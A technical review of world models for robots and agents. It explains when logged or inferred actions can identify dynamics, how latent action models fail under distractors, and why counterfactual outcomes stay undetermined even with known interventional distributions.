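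Control engineers have a similar requirement called persistent excitation: a system's inputs must keep varying in enough independent ways to identify its dynamics. An input signal is persistently exciting of order L if its stretches of L successive values span all L dimensions. A constant signal has order 1 and a sine wave has order 2. Persistent excitation differs from m when the actions respond to the state. If random disturbances keep moving z in the scalar example, the policy a = z produces a signal that is persistently exciting of every order. But A and B still can't be separated, because the action never varies independently of the state. The classical results also assume that engineers can observe the state directly, as Zhang and colleagues note.

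### How a model comes to ignore a logged action

The pair A = 0.8, B = 0 also fits the scalar data perfectly, so a model can receive the action as an input and learn to ignore it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models Dream of Success* for models that predict success or failure. If the policy always takes the same action in a given context, then for every predictor that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and has exactly the same training loss, because it assumes the action the policy takes in that context. A real network may still learn something about other actions from similar contexts, but minimizing the training loss doesn't require it.

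The choice of training target can also make a model ignore actions. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) trained a small JEPA on simulated oscillators whose velocity was hidden. Its predictor advances the features using a matrix H₀ + aH₁, where a is the action, so the size of H₁ relative to H₀ shows how strongly the action affects the prediction. When the training target was the features of the recorded future, this ratio was about 0.03 after training, and the action had almost no influence.

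Radha and Goktas explain that the recorded future already contains the action's effect, so the predictor can match it without using the action input. This explanation is incomplete, because the model in Zhang and colleagues' theorem also predicts the real next observation. The theorem guarantees that the best predictor responds to actions correctly if the actions vary independently of the state and the features preserve the whole state. Without these conditions, a predictor may be able to guess the action from the history, or the encoder may reduce the loss by leaving out whatever the actions change.

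The fix is to sample a new action sequence, run the simulator from the current state with those actions, and use the features of the result as the target. Different actions from the same state now lead to different targets, so a predictor that ignores the action has a higher loss. The ratio rose to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over three runs.

Radha and Goktas altered the actions at test time to check that the model used them. The distance between the prediction and the correct target rose from 0.0082 to between 0.0090 and 0.0132, depending on the alteration. They also tested whether the predicted features revealed the direction of the hidden velocity five steps later. Accuracy was 77% with the correct actions, 73% with no actions, 69% with shuffled ones and 64% with wrong ones. Always guessing the more common answer would give 53%.

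A conventional recurrent network of similar size, trained on the same simulated targets, stayed at 53% whatever actions it received. Better targets therefore don't guarantee that a model will use actions. The fix also requires a simulator that can restart from any state, which a log of past transitions can't provide.

A simpler check for larger models is to shuffle the actions among examples and measure how much the prediction error rises. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, applied it to a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 simulated control tasks and games. They count a model as ignoring actions if shuffling multiplies its error by less than 1.1. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the factor was 1.12. It rose to 1.29 after further training that weighted each task equally, so tasks with long recordings no longer dominated.

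### What demonstrations leave out

Much robot data consists of demonstrations in which an expert completes a task. Experts tend to do similar things in similar situations, so m is likely to be small.

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measured the consequences in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One set of models learned only from 164 demonstrations. For the other set, Pandya went back to every fourth recorded state, added noise to the next eight actions and ran the simulator. This produced 6,013 short branches, some of which Pandya held back for validation and testing. Both sets of models had the same number of training updates, and each result is an average over 15 runs.

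The two sets of models had almost identical errors on recorded actions from new demonstrations, so a standard held-out test would not have revealed any difference. On random actions, the models trained on demonstrations alone were off by 14.8 pixels when predicting the block's position after ten steps, compared with 7.1 pixels for those trained with branches. The demonstration-only models did slightly worse than a baseline that assumed the robot did nothing.

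When a planner used the models to choose actions, the block covered 43.8% of the target with the demonstration-only models and 78.4% with the others. Each model also included a policy that imitated the expert without planning. In the demonstration-only models, this policy reached 72.1%, so planning made the results much worse. A planner searches for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, which favours sequences whose outcomes the model overestimates. The branches reduced this problem but didn't remove it. On average, the better models predicted 10.9 pixels of progress from the planner's chosen sequence, but the actual progress was 1.2 pixels.

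Large video models have the same weakness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six robot world models on expert demonstrations and tested them on 1,750 action sequences, which they also ran in a simulator. The sequences included demonstrations, slightly altered demonstrations, demonstrations transferred to a different starting state, actions from a learned policy, and samples from the full range of feasible actions. They measured error as the distance between the robot's movements in the generated video and in the simulator, with a fixed penalty for visibly broken videos. All six models had larger errors on the non-expert sequences.

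Chen and colleagues then trained the same six models on a mixture that included all these kinds of action. Each model's overall error fell by between 19% and 48%. In a separate test with their own model, they added one kind of data at a time. Samples from the full range of feasible actions reduced the error only from 0.0352 to 0.0336, while the complete mixture reduced it to 0.0264. The learned policy's actions produced the largest drop, but they were added last and might have mattered less in a different order. Keeping the data fixed, Chen and colleagues then added a training objective that penalised the model for mispredicting the difference between two outcomes from the same starting point, which reduced the error further, to 0.0214.

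### Models that predict success for failing actions

When most of the recorded attempts succeed, models tend to predict success even for actions that fail. In an example from the benchmark *MiraBench* (2026), a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but the model's video shows a clean lift. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared existing models' predictions on 100 trajectories from a standard robot dataset and 100 failed ones, and found that the models consistently predicted failures less well.

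Xu and colleagues studied released robot models that predict a score for how well an action sequence will turn out. One model gave scores above 0.5 to 79% of 484 sequences that fail in simulation. Its average score was 0.601 for these failures and 0.603 for the successful sequences they were based on, so it barely distinguished between them.

To repair the model, the researchers took successful demonstrations, kept the beginning of each one, and altered the later actions, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early. They ran every altered sequence to see whether it failed, then trained the model further on both the failures and the successes. In the main run, only 30% of the test failures still scored above 0.5, and scores averaged 0.300 for failures and 0.582 for successes. However, the share of successful altered sequences that the model wrongly marked as failures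 rose from 31% to 38%, and the robot's success rate did not improve.

Xu and colleagues also compared two sources of failures, using 140 failures from each and the same 580 successful sequences. Failures made by altering demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores for success and failure. Failures from a policy's ordinary attempts produced a gap of only 0.014, mostly because they lowered the scores for failing sequences much less. A plausible reason is that an altered demonstration shows two actions and their outcomes from the same situation, which is the kind of variation m measures. But the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, and the test favored the first set because it used the same kinds of alteration.

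Failed trajectories can help train a world model even when they are no use as examples to imitate. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed trajectories with noisy actions to a block-pushing dataset. The success rate of a policy trained to imitate the data fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. The average success rate of policies trained inside a world model learned from the data rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, but this increase is smaller than the variation between runs.

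### Why random actions are not enough

Random actions make m large, but only in the states they reach. A robot arm that moves at random may rarely touch the block, so its log would contain few examples of pushing. This wouldn't matter in the linear setting of Theorem 1, because an action has the same effect in every state.

Hansen and Wang compared sources of data for adapting their model to ten new tasks, with 50 trajectories per task from each source. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

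| Data for the new tasks | Error multiplied by, when actions are shuffled | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Random data made the model much more sensitive to actions, but its planning score was lower than with no new data. The curiosity method, which sought out situations where the model's predictions seemed unreliable, did much better. Expert data did as well as human play, which seems to conflict with the results on demonstrations. But this model had already trained on varied behaviour in 200 other tasks, and the planning test mostly involved the situations that experts visit.

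*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found a similar problem in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Language-model agents learned much less from random moves than from moves chosen by a trained policy. In the random data, one fixed sentence also replaced the agent's reasoning, which may account for part of the difference. Random exploration can be enough when it eventually reaches everything the model needs to learn about. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026), models trained on random walks through mazes could plan routes to distant goals. They did better with longer walks that covered more of the maze, and larger mazes needed more exploration.

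It therefore makes sense to let a competent policy reach the important situations and to vary the actions from there. Pandya did this easily in a simulator. Xu and colleagues also did it with a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup, which meant physically running every altered sequence. Of the 114 altered sequences they used for training, 90 failed.

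## Can actions be learned from video that does not record them?

Everything in the last section depended on recorded actions, which most video lacks. Latent action models infer a code from the change between two frames and use it in place of the missing action.

### How a latent action model works

Most later systems build on LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang (2023) introduced in *Learning to Act without Actions*. LAPO trains two networks together, an inverse model and a forward model. The inverse model receives a frame o and the next frame o', and outputs a code z. The forward model receives o and z, but not o', and predicts o'. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

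Any information about the next frame that the forward model can't predict from the current one has to come from the code z. If z were large enough, the inverse model could copy the next frame into it. Schmidt and Jiang therefore restrict z with vector quantisation, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a short learned list. In a game where little moves unless the player presses a button, the shortest description of a change is usually the button, so the codes should match the buttons.

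Schmidt and Jiang learned codes from video of expert play in 16 games, without action labels, and these codes often formed clusters that closely matched the true actions. They then trained a policy to predict the expert's code in each frame, and used a small labelled set to train a decoder from codes to real actions. With about 200 labelled transitions, the policy outperformed an agent trained for 4 million steps with ordinary reinforcement learning.

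In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used the same idea to build a world model that people can play. They trained the first version on 30,000 hours of video from 2D platform games and allowed only eight codes. After training, they discarded the inverse model and let the user choose a code at each step. The user isn't told what the codes do and has to learn them, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. To measure control, they checked how much worse the predicted frames became when random codes replaced the inferred ones. This test shows that the codes affect the video, but a code that moved only the background would also pass.

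A world model needs a translation from actions to codes, the reverse of what a policy needs. Answering "what if the robot had moved left?" requires knowing which code stands for left, and that code must not stand for anything else.

### The code records whatever varies most

Suppose a robot arm moves in front of a curtain. From one frame to the next, the action changes the image with variance 1, and the curtain independently changes it with variance 4. The code is a single number and both networks are linear. If the code records the arm's movement, the forward model cannot predict the curtain's, and its average squared error is 4. If the code records the curtain's movement, the error is 1. Any mixture of the two gives an error above 1, so training produces a code for the curtain's movement.

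*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. In its model, the next frame is o' = o + q + ε, where o is the current frame, q is the effect of the action, and ε is everything else that changes. If q and ε are uncorrelated with o, training a linear latent action model is equivalent to principal component analysis of q + ε, which finds the directions in which q + ε varies most. A code of d numbers keeps the d directions with the most variance, whether or not the action caused that variance.

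Sensor noise that affects every direction equally doesn't change the order of the directions, so the code still captures the action. Other moving things are a bigger problem. In one simulation, the action had eight dimensions and so did the behaviour of other agents in the scene. When the other agents' effects had a standard deviation of 0.5, against 1 for the action, the code captured the action first. When they had a standard deviation of 2, it captured the other agents first. Changing the code size didn't fix this, because small codes left out the action and large ones included both.

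If the demonstrator usually takes the same action in a given frame, the forward model can learn that action from the frame, and the code only needs to describe departures from it. Expert video is therefore a poor source of codes, for much the same reason that expert logs have a small excitation margin.

The problem remains in the deep networks that real systems use. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, trained LAPO on four simulated walking, hopping and running tasks with video playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing colours. The codes it learned were of little use. They then made several changes, including enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 and predicting learned features instead of pixels. Together these made a linear readout of the true actions eight times more accurate. But the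 larger code also contained information about the background, and policies trained on it were only slightly better than policies trained from scratch on the few labelled trajectories.

In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain why better training alone doesn't help. They separate what the agent controls from an exogenous state, such as the background, that changes by itself. The forward model has to predict the next background, but only the next frame shows it, so the code must carry that information. For linear models, they prove that if the background adds some variation in every direction, every model with the lowest possible loss has a code that depends on the next background.

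They also demonstrated this on robot video with an existing latent action model. Their data had two versions of each movement, each showing a different robot. They gave the inverse model the current frame from one version and the next frame from the other, then had the forward model continue the first version. The output looked like the other robot, whereas a code for the movement alone would have produced the original robot in its new position. On a standard scale of image similarity, the output scored 7.3 decibels worse than a normal prediction when compared with the original robot's next frame, but only 1.9 decibels worse when compared with the other robot's.

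This undermines what-if queries in particular. If a code contains the next background as well as the action, swapping it for another code changes both, so the video doesn't show how the same event would have gone with a different action.

### When one code means left here and right there

A latent action model can fail to give each action a consistent code, even if the action causes all the movement in the video. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives an example in which a robot can move left or right. In one state, code 1 stands for left and code 2 for right. In another state, the codes are swapped. The forward model receives the state along with the code, so it can still predict every frame perfectly.

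The problem does not show up in the training loss, but a fixed translation to real actions no longer works. A decoder trained on labels from the first state will be wrong every time in the second. If both states and both actions are equally common, no fixed translation can be right more than half the time. A decoder that also receives the state could learn both meanings, but it would need labelled examples from every region where the meaning changes. Schmidt and Jiang had already noted this risk and used vector quantisation partly to encourage the model to use the same codes everywhere.

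Lachapelle proves that it can work. The result concerns a finite set of actions, at least as many codes as actions, and unlimited data. The training objective also penalises the inverse model for spreading its probability over several codes. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The outcome of each action changes continuously with the state.
- Different actions have different outcomes in every state.
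- The states in which the recordings contain a given action form one connected region.
- For any two actions, these regions overlap.

The first two assumptions guarantee that each combination of state and action gets a single definite code. The third rules out the swap. If "left" had code 1 in one place and code 2 in another, its code would have to change somewhere on a path between them. Because the inverse model's probabilities vary continuously, they would have to pass through a mixture of the two codes, which the objective penalises. Discrete codes help because a continuous code could change its meaning gradually along the path while each state and action still had a single definite code.

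The fourth assumption stops two actions from sharing a code. If a robot only pushes left at one end of a table and right at the other, the forward model can infer the action from the robot's position, so both actions can share one code.

Experiments on discrete codes seem to conflict with the theorem, but the theorem is about a handful of distinct actions in a world without disturbances, such as a simple video game. Nikulin and colleagues found that vector quantisation made codes much worse even without distracting backgrounds. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that continuous codes with limited capacity could capture the complexity of actions in everyday video, while vector quantisation could not. The simulated robots had continuous actions, which a short list of codes describes poorly. Lachapelle also suspects that the usual form of vector quantisation can still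 allow swaps, because its inverse model can jump from one code to another.

### Telling an action from an accident

The theorem assumes that the state and the action completely determine the next frame. If they don't, video alone may not show whether anyone acted. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television that changes channel from time to time, which could be because it is faulty or because someone out of view is using a remote control.

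The same ambiguity affects how strongly an action determines the next frame. Suppose that frame is one of two images, with equal probability. There may be two actions, each of which always produces a different image, and the demonstrator picks between them at random. Or each action may produce its own image only three quarters of the time, and the other image otherwise. Both explanations give the same video, and Schur proves that recordings of a single demonstrator generally can't be used to tell which is right.

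Several demonstrators sometimes can. If everyone who watches the television sees the channel change equally often, the television is probably responsible. If the rate depends on who is watching, the viewers are probably doing something. Write e for the demonstrator and π_e(a | o) for the probability that this person takes action a after frame o. Then

P(o' | o, e) = Σ P(o' | o, a) π_e(a | o), summing over a

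The left side is observable if each video is labelled with its demonstrator, but the actions' effects and the demonstrators' habits are unknown. Schur assumes that the number of actions is known, that there are at least as many demonstrators as actions, that the actions' effects are linearly independent, and that the demonstrators' habits are "sufficiently scattered". Under these assumptions, the explanation that fits the videos with the least extreme action effects is correct, except that it doesn't name the actions. If the effects also vary continuously over a connected set of observations, names given at one observation apply to all of them, so a few labelled actions are enough to supply the names.

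The requirement on habits is strict. Suppose the channel changes in 10% of minutes when one viewer is watching and in 60% when another is. The least extreme explanation is that one action changes the channel 10% of the time, another changes it 60% of the time, and each viewer always takes the same action. If instead the remote control works every time and the viewers press it in 10% and 60% of minutes, the method gives the wrong answer. With two actions, Schur's condition holds only if, in every state, one demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the second. With more actions, the demonstrators' habits can be more mixed, but for each action in each state, some demonstrator must still never take it.

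The demonstrator's identity must also affect the next frame only through the action. Identity serves a similar purpose to the random dashboard light in the icy road example, except that here nobody has logged the action. The condition fails when people film themselves in different kitchens and the current frame doesn't show every relevant difference. It can also fail when people respond to something outside the frame. For example, if a cautious driver brakes everywhere and a bold one brakes only on ice, the same braking predicts a different outcome depending on who is driving.

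### How many labelled actions does it take?

If a model has eight codes and each matches one action in every situation, one labelled example of each code is enough to translate them all into actions. In practice, codes also contain information other than the action, so labels are usually needed to help learn the codes as well as to translate them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their linear model to predict the true action from the code wherever a label existed. In their simulation, labels for 1% of the data were enough for the code to capture the action despite strong interference from other agents. Nikulin and colleagues did the same with deep networks, using labels for at most 128 of the 5,000 trajectories per task, or about 2.5%. The resulting policies averaged 44% of the performance of policies trained on a fully labelled dataset. Adding the labels during code training improved performance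 by a factor of 4.2 on average. All the methods they compared had the same labels, so the improvement came from when training used them.

Labels also made small codes practical. Shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them. But the benefit of labels didn't carry over to new bodies. When Nikulin and colleagues trained the codes mainly on three tasks and then used labels from the fourth, the resulting policy did no better than one trained from scratch on those labels.

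A world model can also learn from unlabelled video without inferring codes. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft and varied how many of those hours included mouse and keyboard actions. The model receives the real action when the log includes one and a learned placeholder when it doesn't. In the table, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without actions and 100% is that of one trained with all of them. PSNR measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel, and SSIM compares their structure.

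| Hours with actions | Share of the video | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In another test, Hafner and colleagues gave the model actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The training videos of two other regions, the Nether and the End, had no actions. The model still reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM in those regions, which look very different from the Overworld. The controls work much the same way throughout the game, so a model can apparently learn what new places look like from unlabelled video and what the controls do from labelled video of other places.

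These scores come from held-out recordings of human players, so they provide little evidence about actions that people rarely try. The held-out tests on robot demonstrations have the same limitation.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a similar two-stage approach for robots. Meta's researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and then trained a new predictor that takes actions as input. According to Zidan and colleagues, the second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video, and the resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, could plan movements for real robot arms without task-specific training. They call this video "unlabeled", presumably because it had no task or reward labels. It must have included actions, since the predictor was trained to respond to them.

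In this approach, the model learns the effects of a robot's commands from those 62 hours. That data must still include varied actions and be free of hidden confounding, and more internet video wouldn't correct a bias in it.

Newer systems mostly keep the codes and try to connect them better to real controls. *OneLA* (2026) first learns codes from video and freezes them. It then uses labelled trajectories to train a small network for each kind of control, which translates commands into codes, and trains one shared world model on the resulting codes. A what-if query needs translation in this direction. But a command can only determine the part of the code that describes the action. If the code also describes the background, the network has to fill in a typical one.

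*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* learns from videos that share no common body. Its codes mostly describe changes at particular places in the camera's view, rather than the movement of a particular hand or wheel. The researchers could still train a controller to translate known actions into codes, and their model planned about as well as models trained with real actions. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes only from videos of people and adds labelled robot demonstrations later. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) uses one pretrained video model as both the inverse and the forward model, with training data from 46 robot, human and simulation sources. Robot policies pretrained on its codes outperformed π0.5, an existing robot model, in simulation and in the real world.

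### Can other signals replace the labels?

Labels help because they show which changes the agent caused. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) get this information from image segmentation instead. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and an existing segmentation model tracks the agent through the video. Their method, MaskLAM, then counts prediction errors only on the agent's pixels, so describing the background in the code does not reduce the error.

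MaskLAM was compared with several alternatives on two sets of simulated tasks with distracting backgrounds. One set involves walking, hopping and running, and the other a robot arm. Scores are relative to the expert that produced the data.

| Method | Extra signal while learning the codes | Walking and running: return | Robot arm: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| LAOF | Optical flow | 0.09 | 0.58 |
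| LAPO-Slots | Division of the scene into objects | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| MaskLAM | Segmentation of the agent | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| LAOM-Labels | 128,000 labelled actions | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Segmentation worked as well as labels on the robot arm tasks but not on the others. Fechner and colleagues found that MaskLAM's codes contained about as much information about the true actions as the label-trained codes, even on the walking and running tasks. They suspect that codes trained with labels stay more reliable when a policy's own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations.

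MaskLAM still needs some labels to translate its codes, but on the robot arm tasks it came close to its best performance with only 2,000. The segmentation doesn't have to be precise. On those tasks, its codes were still more informative about the true actions than those of LAPO, LAOF or LAPO-Slots after the agent's outline was grown or shrunk by up to three pixels.

These scores measure how well a policy imitates an expert, not how well a model predicts the results of other actions. MaskLAM's forward model gets no training signal from pixels outside the agent, so it doesn't learn what happens to a cup that the robot pushes. A separate world model could take MaskLAM's codes as input, but it would still have to learn what happens to the cup.

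Optical flow estimates how each part of an image moves between frames, and existing networks can compute it without any labels. Lee and colleagues prove a result for linear models in which the code must predict a target, which can be either optical flow or action labels. Suppose changing the background alters the target by a squared distance of at most η. Then, between two recordings of the same movement against different backgrounds, the part of the code that predicts the target differs on average by at most 6 times the prediction error plus 3η. The value of η is zero for true action labels but may not be for optical flow, because a moving curtain in the background also produces flow.

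This may be why results with flow are mixed. *LAFP* (2026) reports that adding flow improved and stabilised training when labelled actions were extremely scarce. Fechner and colleagues tested flow without labels, and it performed about the same as plain LAPO on one set of tasks and somewhat worse on the other. Flow therefore looks more useful as a supplement to labels than as a replacement for them. *LAFP* also reports that labelling around 10% of the data consistently improves imitation by a large margin.

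Another option is to record the same movement under two different conditions. Lee and colleagues infer the code from one recording and use it to predict the next frame in the other. Anything that appears in only one recording doesn't help with this prediction, so training favours what the two share, which is more likely to be the action. In a small grid world with random background pixels, both this method and training with action labels kept the codes consistent even when the background noise was strong. Two synchronised cameras can provide such pairs, with viewpoint as the condition that differs. They don't help the model ignore a moving curtain that both cameras can see, because its movement appears in both recordings.

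## If the average effect of every action is known, why is the counterfactual still undetermined?

Suppose the problems so far, which all concern the effects of actions, are solved. The log records every action, the actions vary enough, there is no hidden confounding, and there is enough data to learn the exact distribution of outcomes for every action in every state. A model that has learned these distributions can answer any interventional query. It still can't answer a counterfactual one, because the distributions show how often each outcome occurs under a and under a', but not how the outcomes of the two actions pair up in individual events.

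*Counterfactual World Models* illustrates this with a hidden disturbance U that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Under action a, the outcome is U. Under a', the outcome is U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. In both worlds, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely under either action, so any experiment that tries one action per event has the same distribution of results in both. Suppose a produced 0.9. Under a', the outcome would have been 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

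The average effect of switching from a to a' is zero in both worlds. In the first, the effect is zero in every event. In the second, it is 1 − 2U, which ranges from −1 to +1 across events.

The toy river has the same ambiguity. In its equation, the current pushes the boat the same way whatever the rudder does, so a boat that went 5 metres right under right rudder would have gone 1 metre right under left rudder. But a river might have eddies that catch the hull differently depending on which way it turns. A boat swept right under right rudder would then have been swept left under left rudder, and gone 5 metres left. A log of single trips, however long, would look the same on both rivers. We prefer the first explanation because of what we know about currents, just as we preferred hidden ice to badly made brakes.

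### The best possible guess

*Counterfactual World Models* also calculates the best accuracy any estimator could achieve without information about which of the two worlds it is in. The estimator is given both exact outcome distributions and the fact that a produced u, and it must predict the outcome under a'. Its score is its average squared error in the world where that error is larger.

The best strategy is to guess 1/2 every time. The evidence is the same in both worlds, so the guess must be the same too, but the correct answers are u and 1 − u. These are equally far from 1/2 on opposite sides, so moving the guess closer to one moves it away from the other. Guessing 1/2 gives an average squared error of 1/12, which is the variance of the outcome under a'. An estimator that had never seen the outcome of a could do equally well, so in this worst case observing that outcome does not reduce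 the error.

Using the observed outcome can make the estimate worse than ignoring it. An estimator that assumes the first world and copies the observed outcome makes no error there, but in the second world its average squared error is 1/3, four times that of always guessing 1/2. This is a worst-case result. Someone with good reason to believe in the first world should copy the outcome, but that reason has to come from outside the data.

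### Why inferring the noise gives no unique answer

A generative world model produces varied outcomes by drawing random noise and converting it into a next state. This seems to offer a way around the problem. We could find the noise that would have produced the observed outcome under a, then feed the same noise into the model under a'. If T_a is the function that turns noise into outcomes under a, and y is the observed outcome, the answer is

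T_a'(T_a⁻¹(y))

These are the steps of abduction, action and prediction from the first section, with the model's noise in place of the real disturbance. The relabelling theorem in *Counterfactual World Models* shows that the answer is arbitrary. Let G_a be any one-to-one rearrangement of the noise values that leaves their distribution unchanged, such as replacing n with 1 − n when n is uniform between 0 and 1. Build a new model that rearranges the noise before converting it, and use a different rearrangement for each action. Every outcome keeps exactly the same probability under every action, so the new model fits any log as well as the old one. But its answer to the counterfactual query is now

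T_a'(G_a'(G_a⁻¹(T_a⁻¹(y))))

If the rearrangement is the same for both actions, the two G terms cancel and the answer stays the same; otherwise, the answer generally changes. Training on single outcomes does not favor models that use the same labels for both actions, and no held-out test on single outcomes can show whether a model does. By the converse of the theorem, any two invertible models that use the same noise distribution and predict the same outcome probabilities differ only by a relabelling of this kind.

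When the outcome has more than one dimension, there are usually infinitely many relabellings. Suppose the outcome is a point on a map, and every action scatters it around the same centre with independent normal disturbances of equal variance, one north-south and one east-west. Rotating the scatter around its centre leaves its distribution unchanged, and a model can use a different angle for each action. If the observed outcome is 3 metres from the centre, the counterfactual outcome under another action could be anywhere on the circle of radius 3 metres around that centre.

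*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) had already used rotations to prove that learned structural causal models can leave counterfactuals undetermined. The proof holds even when the learner knows which variables affect which and has unlimited data with no hidden confounding. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) shows that independence between the disturbance and the action isn't enough to determine the counterfactual, even when each outcome under a given action comes from exactly one value of the disturbance. Abduction in such a model yields a single value, but that value may represent a different physical disturbance under another action.

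For a robot, the disturbance might be the exact friction in a grasp or a slight error in an object's position. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) points out that two models can give the same visible trajectories but infer different hidden details for the same attempt. Their counterfactual predictions then differ.

A trained network will still return one answer, which depends on its architecture, starting weights and training details. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to measure how much that answer can vary. After training one model, they train a second to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first model's counterfactuals as much as possible. In one test, the disturbance was a single number and increasing it always raised the outcome, an assumption that fixes the coupling. The second model's fit began to worsen as soon as its counterfactuals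 differed from the first model's.

In another test, the disturbance and the outcome each had two dimensions. The second model could still fit well while its counterfactuals disagreed with the first model's by an average squared difference of up to about 1, where 1 is the average squared change that the intervention causes. In the worst case, the first model's counterfactuals were therefore about as inaccurate as assuming that the intervention changes nothing. The method is better at exposing ambiguity than at ruling it out, because the optimiser may fail to find a rival model that exists.

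### What the data still rule out

Experiments limit the coupling but don't determine it. Suppose a succeeds in 60% of events and a' in 70%. The probability of harm is the share of events in which switching from a to a' would turn success into failure. It can't exceed 0.3, because a' fails in only 30% of events. It could be zero, if a' succeeds wherever a does. The table shows both extremes and the case where the two outcomes are independent.

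| Type of event | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions succeed | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Only a succeeds (switching harms) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Only a' succeeds (switching helps) | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Neither succeeds | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |

In every column, the average effect is the same: the share of events in which switching helps is 10 percentage points higher than the share in which it harms. We can measure that difference as precisely as we like in an experiment and still not know whether switching does harm in none of the events or in 30% of them.

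The same arithmetic applies to a particular event. Suppose the choice between a and a' was random, and a failed. If a would fail in 40% of all events, and a would fail but a' would succeed in between 10% and 40% of all events, then the probability that a' would have succeeded in this one is between 25% and 100%. That range is too wide to settle the legal question of whether the failure was avoidable "more likely than not". But if a succeeded 20% of the time and a' 90%, the probability would be at least 87.5%, which would settle it.

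Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), give a general procedure for finding such bounds. They observe that different sets of equations can produce the same probabilities but give different answers to the counterfactual query. For two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the only thing that matters about a disturbance is which of the four types in the table it produces. We can therefore treat the shares of the types as unknowns, require them to match the data, and find the smallest and largest values the query can take.

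For numerical outcomes, the spread of the data similarly constrains how much the effect of switching varies. If the outcome has a standard deviation of σ under a and σ' under a', the standard deviation of the effect across events is between |σ − σ'| and σ + σ'. So if outcomes vary more under one action than the other, switching can't have the same effect every time. The effect can also vary when the spreads are equal, as in the example with U and 1 − U, where it varies as much as these limits allow.

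Some planners already use the probability of harm. Yang and colleagues designed one for robots that rejects a switch to a new plan if it would too often make things worse in the same situation. They also prove that single-outcome data determine neither the individual effect of a switch nor its probability of harm. The planner's estimate of that probability therefore comes partly from the coupling built into the model. Using the upper bound on the probability would be safer, but the planner would then reject many harmless switches.

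### Predictors that return a single number

Rovai (2026), in *WorldKernel*, tested how a predictor responds to a query when the data don't determine the answer. In one example, the success rate is 0.5 without a treatment and 0.7 with it. The query is the probability that someone who succeeded with the treatment would have failed without it. If the treatment never hurts anyone, the answer is 0.2/0.7, or 0.286. If the outcomes with and without treatment are independent, it is 0.5. The largest value consistent with the rates is 0.714. Rovai gave the full observational and experimental tables to Claude, Anthropic's language model, five times, and it answered 0.40 each time.

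In another example, a treatment worked partly through an intermediate variable, as a drug might work partly by improving sleep. Its direct effect is the effect it would have if the intermediate variable kept the value it would have had without the treatment. Even together, the results of all experiments that set the treatment and the intermediate variable only narrow the direct effect to between −0.381 and +0.187, so they don't show whether it was harmful or beneficial. Claude still answered −0.09 every time.

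Rovai then generated 300 random causal models for each kind of query. On the first kind, the language model's answers were outside the possible range for 28% of the causal models. A simple baseline that treated the outcomes as independent always gave a possible answer, but it was still off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.23 for the language model. On direct effects, the baseline got the sign wrong for 27% of the causal models. The intervals were guaranteed to contain the true value, because they include every value consistent with the data.

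Rovai's conclusion that prediction "cannot represent uncertainty over counterfactual couplings" is too strong. The two failures have different causes. An impossible answer is a mistake that better arithmetic would fix, and a language model could calculate the bounds in this example in a few lines. A possible but unjustified answer is the more serious problem for world models, because their training rewards accurate probabilities for each action but not reporting a range of couplings. The experiment also doesn't measure how a trained world model behaves, because the language model was only reading tables.

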